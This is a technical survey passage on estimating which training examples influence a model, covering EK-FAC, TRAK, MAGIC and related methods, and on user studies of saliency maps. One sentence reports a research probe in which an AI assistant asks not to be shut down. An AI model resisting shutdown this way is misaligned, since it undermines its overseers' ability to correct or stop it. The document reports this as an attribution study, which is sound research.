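The sum of a group's influence scores also doesn't show how much those scores vary. A total near zero may come from members with little effect or from members with large effects in opposite directions. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this spread as half the variance of the members' influence scores, before scaling for removal. In logistic regression, a simple neural network and ResNet-9, the summed score tended to have larger errors for groups with a larger spread.

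Their remedy divides the group into two clusters with similar gradients and adjusts each cluster's contribution to account for how removing the group changes the curvature. They tested it on random groups using $R^2$, which reaches 1 only if the predicted changes have the right size as well as the right order. Rescaling the usual sum by one factor per group improved $R^2$, and weighting the two clusters separately improved it further. When they removed 30% of the dog and fish photographs from a logistic regression model, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.891 with the single factor to 0.945 with separate weights. For ResNet-9 with 1% of the training data removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

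These values are much higher than the correlations Basu and colleagues found for groups, but Choi and colleagues measured accuracy against the PBRF rather than retraining. The PBRF and retraining should give nearly the same result for a logistic regression that has converged, if damping is weak. They may differ widely for ResNet-9, so an $R^2$ of 0.975 does not show that the method can predict how the network would behave if it were retrained without those photographs.

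## How is training-example influence estimated for large models?

Computing influence scores already took minutes per test input for BERT, and newer language models have billions of parameters and learn from far more text. The two slow steps are multiplying the inverse Hessian by the test gradient and computing the gradient of every training example. Methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples are called *training data attribution* methods. Most recent ones speed up one of these steps or follow the training process, which influence functions leave out.

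### Retraining on random subsets

The most direct method uses no gradients at all. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data, record each model's loss on a test example, and fit a linear regression that predicts this loss from the subset. The result is a *datamodel*:

$$f(w) \approx b - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the subset and 0 if not, $f(w)$ is the test loss after training on that subset, and $b$ is a constant. A positive $\tau_i$ means that example $i$ lowers the test loss, as with influence scores.

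The regression is fit to the results of real retraining, but it has one coefficient per training example, so a dataset of 50,000 images requires training a very large number of models. This rules out the method for large networks. A linear datamodel also adds up the separate effects of each example. According to *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), this can discard information about how examples interact, which nonlinear datamodels preserve better.

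### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining on random subsets can also test any other attribution method. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) compares a method's predictions with the results for $m$ random sets of examples $S_1, \dots, S_m$, all of the same size. For each set, researchers remove its examples, retrain, and measure the change in test loss, $\Delta(S_j)$. The method's prediction is the sum of the removed examples' scores, and the LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and results:

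$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \big]_{j=1}^{m},\; \big[\Delta(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{m} \Big)$$

Researchers usually average it over many test examples.

Take the earlier model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a test example at 1. The influence scores were 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and −4.5. Suppose a cruder method scores examples by their closeness to the test example and gives them 4, 2, 1 and 0. Removing every possible pair gives these results:

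| Removed pair | Sum of influence scores | Sum of closeness scores | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.75 | 6 | 10.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 5.63 |
| 1 and 10 | −2.25 | 4 | −3.38 |
| 2 and 10 | −3 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 and 10 | −3.75 | 1 | −4.38 |

The influence scores rank all six pairs correctly, so their LDS is 1, although the first predicted change is only about a third of the true one. The closeness scores swap two neighbouring pairs and still have an LDS of 0.94, even though they don't mark the 10 as harmful. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the LDS, because every set has the same size. A high LDS therefore shows that a method can rank the outcomes of removal, but not that it correctly predicts the size of the changes or separates helpful examples from harmful ones.

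### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, calculated influence scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The difficulty was inverting the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Because they used this matrix, their scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function, not the result of retraining.

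In an ordinary layer, the gradient for a weight is the product of the weight's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (K-FAC) uses this structure to split the matrix for layer $\ell$ into two small ones:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[ aa^{\top} \otimes ss^{\top} \big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^{\top}\big] = A \otimes S$$

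The vector $a$ holds the layer's inputs and $s$ holds the derivatives for its outputs. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so a computer only has to invert the two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so $G_\ell$ has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 17 million.

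This shortcut assumes that inputs and output derivatives vary independently, and it ignores curvature between layers. The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EK-FAC, repairs some of the damage. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds, $Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S$, but measures the curvature along each one from the actual gradients:

$$(G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^{\top}$$

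The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the measured curvatures. Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model. Each new test text then needs only matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as the older stochastic estimate, and better than a plain product of gradients.

The remaining obstacle was the training gradients, because computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much processing as pretraining itself. One solution was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the test text, but this misses any influence that does not depend on shared words. Another was to compress the test gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and each training gradient could be used for all the test texts before being discarded. With this method, Grosse and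 colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

### Which texts influence a language model

Grosse and colleagues measured how much a training sequence raises the log-probability of a given completion. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. For eight completions they examined in the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. They conclude that typical outputs draw on many texts rather than a memorised handful.

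As models grew, the influential training sequences also became more abstractly related to the test text. One test text was an arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For a model with 810 million parameters, a highly influential sequence came from a lawsuit over the clips that secure an elevator. For the largest model, one calculated the average number of friends in a group. In another test text, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. The small model's top sequences shared words with this text, such as "continue" and "existing", while the large model's included a scene from a novel in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew. Grosse and colleagues also translated test texts into Korean and Turkish, and found that English sequences kept more of their influence on the translations in larger models.

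Grosse and colleagues selected these examples. They left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens (words or parts of words) because these often looked irrelevant, though they do not know whether such sequences reflect errors or real influence. For the clips problem, they skipped five further sequences for the small model and showed the second-ranked one for the large model. They also studied pretrained models, so their analysis concerns how a response became available to the model, not why a fine-tuned assistant chose it.

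Despite this abstraction, word order mattered a great deal. A sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and the influence fell to almost zero when the order was reversed. So a text that mentions the first president of the United States and then names George Washington should help the model complete "The first President of the United States was", but one that gives the name first should hardly help. This is plausible because the models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it.

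### Comparing gradients at lower cost

*TRAK* (2023) shortens the gradients themselves. The method trains several models on random subsets of the data and computes each example's gradient, using the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in place of the loss. It then multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a vector $\varphi$ of only $k$ numbers. Random projection roughly preserves the products between vectors if $k$ is large enough. For each model, the score is

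$$\tau(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \varphi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \varphi(z)\,(1 - p_z)$$

where $\Phi$ has one row for each training example and $p_z$ is the probability of the correct label for $z$. The method combines the results from all the models. In effect, it treats the network as a logistic regression on projected gradients, and $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian. For a network with 10 million parameters and $k = 1{,}000$, the matrix to invert has a million entries instead of 100 trillion. With $K$ models, the method needs $K$ gradients for every training and test example.

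*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Treating the model as linear causes a substantial error, but TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting to too few dimensions can destroy this ability.

Another shortcut swaps the roles of the training and test examples. The influence formula multiplies a test gradient and a training gradient with a symmetric matrix between them, so if training on $z$ would change the loss on the test text, training on the test text should similarly change the loss on $z$. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model for ten steps to make its own output more likely and, separately, for ten steps to make it less likely.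 They then rank training texts by the absolute difference in loss between the two versions. Once set up, this method needs no gradient for each training text, but it does not separate helpful texts from harmful ones. In a test on only four outputs, removing the top-ranked texts and retraining a small model raised the loss on the output more than using the rankings from three other methods did.

### Following gradients through training

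Influence functions and EK-FAC use only the finished model. But training consists of steps, and the effect of an example depends on when the model saw it. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure, an example $z$ in step $t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. To first order, this lowers the test loss by $\eta_t$ times the product of the two gradients. *TracIn*, a method from 2020, adds up these reductions:

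$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The sum covers the steps that used $z$, or in practice a few saved checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, and its cost is one gradient per example and checkpoint. However, it ignores what later steps do to the change. *Unrolling* includes them. For an example left out of step $t_0$ in a run of $T$ steps, the estimated rise in test loss is

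$$\eta_{t_0}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{t_0+1} H_{t_0+1})\, g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the example's gradient at step $t_0$, $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so 12% of it remains after 20 steps. With a curvature of −1, each step multiplies the change by 1.1, so it grows almost sevenfold in 20 steps.

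The formula assumes SGD, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that carries over part of earlier gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. To test it, they left one example out of one step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the actual change in loss with the change each formula predicted. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

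| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the correct optimiser improves the correlation in every row, but in the first row the correlation is still close to zero after a sixfold improvement. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step's effect as linear. Deng and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so influence is hardest to estimate for examples used early in a long run.

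### Differentiating the whole run with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through training exactly. They give every example a weight of 1 and treat the final test loss as a function $f(w)$ of these weights, as in a datamodel. The change after removing a set $S$ is then approximately

$$\Delta(S) \approx - \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w = \mathbf{1}}$$

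An algorithm finds the derivatives by working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it reloads the model and batch, records how the examples' weights affected the final loss through that step, and passes the remaining derivative back to the previous step. The only remaining approximation is to treat the effect of removing an example as linear.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the standard of comparison by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. Any difference after retraining is then due to the removed examples, not to the random variation that spoiled Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test. With 1% of the examples removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The best earlier method reached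 about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and the earlier methods were no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Part of this gap is due to the setting, which favours a method that differentiates the same training run it is tested on.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for data attribution and compares four methods on GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on WikiText, used 50 test texts, and retrained it 400 times.

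| Method | What it uses from training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | a few segments, each with constant curvature and gradients | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint, with projected gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is accurate, but each test example needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, a pass takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. This is far faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but for thousands of images MAGIC is slower than both. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use fewer passes by running each one for a weighted combination of test examples. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, their method reached an LDS of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for all 500 passes. The LDS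 for all 500 passes fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the training set instead of 1%, because the effect of removal is less linear for larger sets.

MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which slightly different weights give only slightly different derivatives. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training the model for a few hundred steps beforehand often fixes this, but MAGIC then gives no scores to the examples used in those steps.

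### Long runs and different seeds

Most of these strong results concern short training runs or fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* tests MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps on a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is roughly $10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the derivative's size fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

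Short windows worked much better. In a model with 152 million parameters, the paper scored only 100 steps at a time, starting from checkpoints saved before, during and after the model learned to combine addition and multiplication. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three.

The scores did not carry over to other runs, however. When the same blocks of text were used in training with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the original and new influence rankings was at most 0.09. But in every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

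The average score of these kinds of text was close to zero, but when the researchers removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing random blocks. The scores apply to small changes within a short window, and removing a whole kind of text for several passes through the data is a much larger change. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so some of their effect may have come from teaching the format.

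These results affect how far we can trust the findings of Grosse and colleagues, who checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function and not against retraining. An LDS of 0.257 on GPT-2 gives little reason to believe that removing a particular top-ranked passage would change the model's answer. The finding that influence becomes more abstract as models get larger is about kinds of text, and the patterns in *MathaMAGICal* also recurred at that level. This finding could therefore hold even if many individual rankings are wrong, but neither result tests this directly.

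### Finding the texts that taught a fact

Another way to check attribution is to teach a model something it could have learned from only a few known texts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. They then asked about a fact and measured *recall*, the share of the fact's source texts that an attribution method ranked at the top.

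As the number of texts per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Irrelevant texts worded like the question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, then

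$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\; \nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When the model gives the correct token a probability $p$ of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the influence score, and averaging over a long document shrinks their contribution further. In one test with 50 texts per fact and misleading texts added, a plain product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Using log-odds alone raised recall to 0.35, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens alone raised it to 0.30, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

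The factor $1 - p$ is the same training-loss term Koh and Liang found they could not leave out. Measuring the effect of removing an example is different from finding the examples that taught the model a fact. If 50 texts state the same fact, removing one changes little, so each can correctly get a low score even though together they taught the model the fact. In the earlier case of a perfectly fitted model, the only example that had taught it an output also scored zero. Using log-odds can recover such examples, and on a separate benchmark of real facts it also improved retraining-test results by up to 4.9 times. It may therefore suit large language models better than it suited Koh and Liang's digit classifier.

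### How far the methods agree

Different methods may give different lists of influential texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others compared texts by the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from methods of the same type agreed moderately. Agreement between types was low and varied with the task but was similar across models.

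Earlier studies often found that different types of influence-estimation methods perform about equally well in applications such as tracing facts. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on which of two texts matters more but still rank the whole training set differently. Their study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it does not show which ranking is more accurate.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

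If influence scores are right, a developer should be able to strengthen a behaviour by giving more weight to the examples that support it, or weaken it by deleting them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with one to seven billion parameters, looking at whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, selected the 2.5% predicted to help this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to harm it most, and fine-tuned again with the data in the same order.

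Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in these examples but replaced the responses. Replacements that declined to answer made the model decline more often, and replacements that attempted an answer made it decline less often. These effects were much larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

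Rewriting shows that the ranking contains useful information, but it does not confirm the scores, because a new response has a new gradient that the formula did not include. The ranking may be useful because it finds questions similar to those in the test, where a new response has the most effect. For example, one of the supposedly helpful examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a related argument about pretraining, that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

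Deletion can work as predicted under other conditions. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity and scored individual tokens with MAGIC, a method that follows the whole fine-tuning run. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC scores from a single model, removed a smaller share of the data, and measured how often the model declined to answer, although the scores predict changes in loss. Any of these differences could explain their weaker result.

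## What can people learn from saliency maps and influential examples?

The tests described so far compare explanations with the model but don't involve the people meant to use them. User studies give people a task and measure whether explanations help them do it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, all of which measured people's performance and not just their opinion of the maps.

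Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation, and the results were mixed. Among these 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts overlap because one study can find a benefit under some conditions and harm under others, and they don't measure how large the effects were. The studies also varied in quality, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

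### When maps help

Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its faults, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird. Saliency maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, and most consistently when people were looking for a bias. In interviews, professional developers also said they used maps to check their guesses about which features a model relied on. But maps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar classes.

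Saliency maps did not help people classify everyday objects, and they rarely helped doctors classify medical images. The few apparent benefits were mostly measured against random guessing. Maps did help in teaching, where marking the parts that distinguish similar species improved learners' accuracy on a later test.

The effect also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps mainly helped when its prediction was wrong, because they could show that the AI had used the wrong part of the image. They helped in tasks about the image only when the prediction was right. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors recognise a disease that was present, but also led them to diagnose it in normal images.

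Müller concludes that saliency maps help when the location of the highlighted pixels is enough to show what the model uses. If a map for "wolf" highlights the snow, the viewer can see that the model is wrongly relying on the background, but if a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out what about the ear matters.

This conclusion comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways, and Müller had to infer from their descriptions what each task required of people. A stronger test would use the same procedure for several tasks.

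### Predicting a network's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 people recruited online. After screening, about 240 remained for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 for each kind of explanation. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a map for each. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images, shown without maps so that the maps could not reveal the answers.

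In one task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half its answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. In another, it classified leaves from two plant families by details such as veins and edges. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the network, in case any map made people pay closer attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

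| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching regions | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad clearly helped people discover that the network used the background. For the leaves, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes. The best method therefore depends on the task, perhaps because a coarse map is enough to show a snowy background but not the veins of a leaf.

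Colin and colleagues looked for the reason the fox maps failed. They scored each method's faithfulness with a deletion test, but the more faithful methods were no more useful, and if anything slightly less. They then measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. The maps helped less when these regions were more alike, and the foxes' regions were very alike. The three tasks also differ in their networks and photographs, so this comparison does not isolate the cause. But it fits the idea that people needed to know what to look for, while the fox maps showed them where to look.

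A smaller study also found only a modest gain. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results for them. Those who also saw saliency maps for these images were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The maps drew their attention to particular features, but they still had little ability to predict what the network would do.

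### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who rely on a classifier also need to notice when it is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to use the explanation rather than their own knowledge. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

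A second task avoids this tendency to agree by showing four possible classes for one photograph, each with its own map. Participants had to pick the correct class, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. They were better at identifying the class the network had predicted, with 53.6% accuracy even when that class was wrong. The maps thus gave people some information about the network's prediction but didn't help them correct it.

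Some people could not read a heatmap even when it showed exactly how a network scored a class. The network BagNet produces one heatmap per class. As with a class activation map, each heatmap adds up to the class score, and BagNet chooses the class with the highest score. Participants could therefore find its answer by picking the strongest of four maps. For birds, they did this in 50.4% of cases when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The differences between the leading classes were often too small to see.

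Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, where opinions differ widely. That objection concerns the ratings HIVE collected for a different kind of network, one that compares parts of an image with stored examples. It is weaker against a task where people choose among four classes.

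The HIVE results are a reason for caution about studies that measure trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating could mean that the map is informative, or only that people tend to believe predictions that come with an explanation.

Other recent studies use tasks with correct answers, but a person could do well on these tasks without being able to predict the model's answer for a new image. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants classified photographs from masked versions. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants had to identify which object in a photograph a map was meant to show. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five sets of examples.

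### Looking for a fault that nobody has mentioned

The husky task suggests that maps can expose a network's reliance on the background. In practice, though, people may not have been told what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case by training networks to rely on a cue planted in one class of training images. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time.

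In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, decided whether to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for a set of concepts, influential training images or only the predictions. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

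| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty model, but with a median of 3, they did not reject it. Only participants who had the warning and used TCAV rejected it. Influential images produced the same median for sound and faulty models, so they raised doubts without helping people identify the faulty model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues calculated the influence scores on a simpler model trained to imitate the network, which may have made these images less informative.

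Maps can also highlight features that a network ignores. The researchers compared gradient maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. Someone who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the network uses it. The blurred background was harder to detect with every method, including TCAV, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

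*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Such a score can show that explanations of sound and faulty models differ, but a person still has to notice and understand the difference.

### What a highlighted region leaves open

A saliency map for "zebra" might highlight a patch of the animal's coat. The network may be responding to the black and white colours, the texture of the stripes or the shape of the flank, and the map would look the same in each case. Colin and colleagues give the example of a highlighted ear, which could matter because it is pointed, narrow or broad at the base. The user has to change one property at a time and run the network again to find out which one matters.

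In an example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, the saliency map for a correctly recognised train highlights the lines beneath it, which suggests that the network uses rails to recognise trains. In another photograph, the network wrongly detects a train, and the map highlights edges that only resemble rails. The second map helps to interpret the first, but the user has to find both photographs and connect them.

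Claims about a whole class require many such comparisons. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues describe a user inspecting maps one at a time and forming a hypothesis about the model. But according to Müller, a study by Balayn and colleagues found that even AI experts sometimes settled on one problem after a few examples and stopped looking for others. Alqaraawi and colleagues therefore call for explanations that go beyond single images.

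How software draws a saliency map also affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps fitted the object in a photograph. The answers depended on whether the map appeared as a heatmap, contour lines or a plain mask. People were more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little.

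Users may also have different questions in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes why the network predicted "sports car" from why it predicted that class rather than another. Either question can concern a narrow class or a broad group. A map made for one of these questions can mislead someone asking another.

### Which feature of an influential photograph mattered?

Influential training examples have a similar limitation. If the top-ranked photographs for a zebra all show zebras on dry grass, the network may have learned from the stripes, the grass or both. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues point out that a user can discover a hospital tag this way only by picking a test image with the tag and then noticing that the top-ranked training images have it too.

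A faulty model can even look better by this kind of evidence. One common check on a ranking is the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image. This share rose when the network relied on a planted cue, so a user who saw only matching classes might feel reassured.

Han and colleagues proposed influential examples partly because a saliency map may show which words were important to a language model's prediction but not why. They studied a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. For "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the training examples that most supported the prediction included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself. This suggests that the model relies on shared words, which no single highlighted word could show. But the reader has to spot the pattern, and the examples that most opposed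 the prediction also shared many words.

Saliency maps and influential examples do not always agree. Han and colleagues removed one word from each test sentence and checked how many of the top 0.1% of influential examples stayed the same. When the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, removing the word that most supported the prediction, according to the map, changed the list most, as expected, and 65% of the examples stayed. In the task with two sentences, removing the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list most, and only 33% stayed. The comparison does not show which explanation was right.

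Some methods can narrow down the relevant feature. Koh and Liang use a derivative to estimate which pixels in a training image matter, but like a saliency map, this only gives locations. Han and colleagues use influence scores to measure the effect of a shortcut, such as shared words, but the user has to suspect the shortcut first.

User studies of example-based explanation mostly use similar images rather than influential ones. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues, saliency maps were no more effective than the nearest training images. Other studies in Müller's review found that examples helped more when the AI was right about unfamiliar images, and maps helped more when it was wrong about familiar ones. Finding similar images does not require influence scores, so these results do not show that people benefit from influence rankings.

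### Outliers and relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe in *RelatIF* that the training examples ranked as most influential are often outliers or mislabelled images with a high loss, and that the same ones appear for many different predictions. This is useful for finding faults in the data, but a person who asks why the network recognised a particular zebra learns little from a mislabelled photograph that affects many other predictions too.

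Their remedy is to ask which example affects the test loss most for a given amount of change to the model. One version of this *relative influence* divides the influence score by the size of the change in the parameters, and another divides it by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \rVert} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z, z)}}$$

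Suppose the test loss depends only on the first of two parameters, with a slope of 1. An outlier shifts the two parameters by 3 and 4, and a typical example shifts them by 2 and 0. Their influence scores are 3 and 2, so the outlier ranks higher. The first version of relative influence divides these scores by the lengths of the shifts, 5 and 2, which gives 0.6 and 1, so the typical example ranks higher.

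Barshan and colleagues compared ordinary influence scores with relative influence on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using each method to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. With ordinary scores, the 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.511. With relative influence, the entries included about 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.928.

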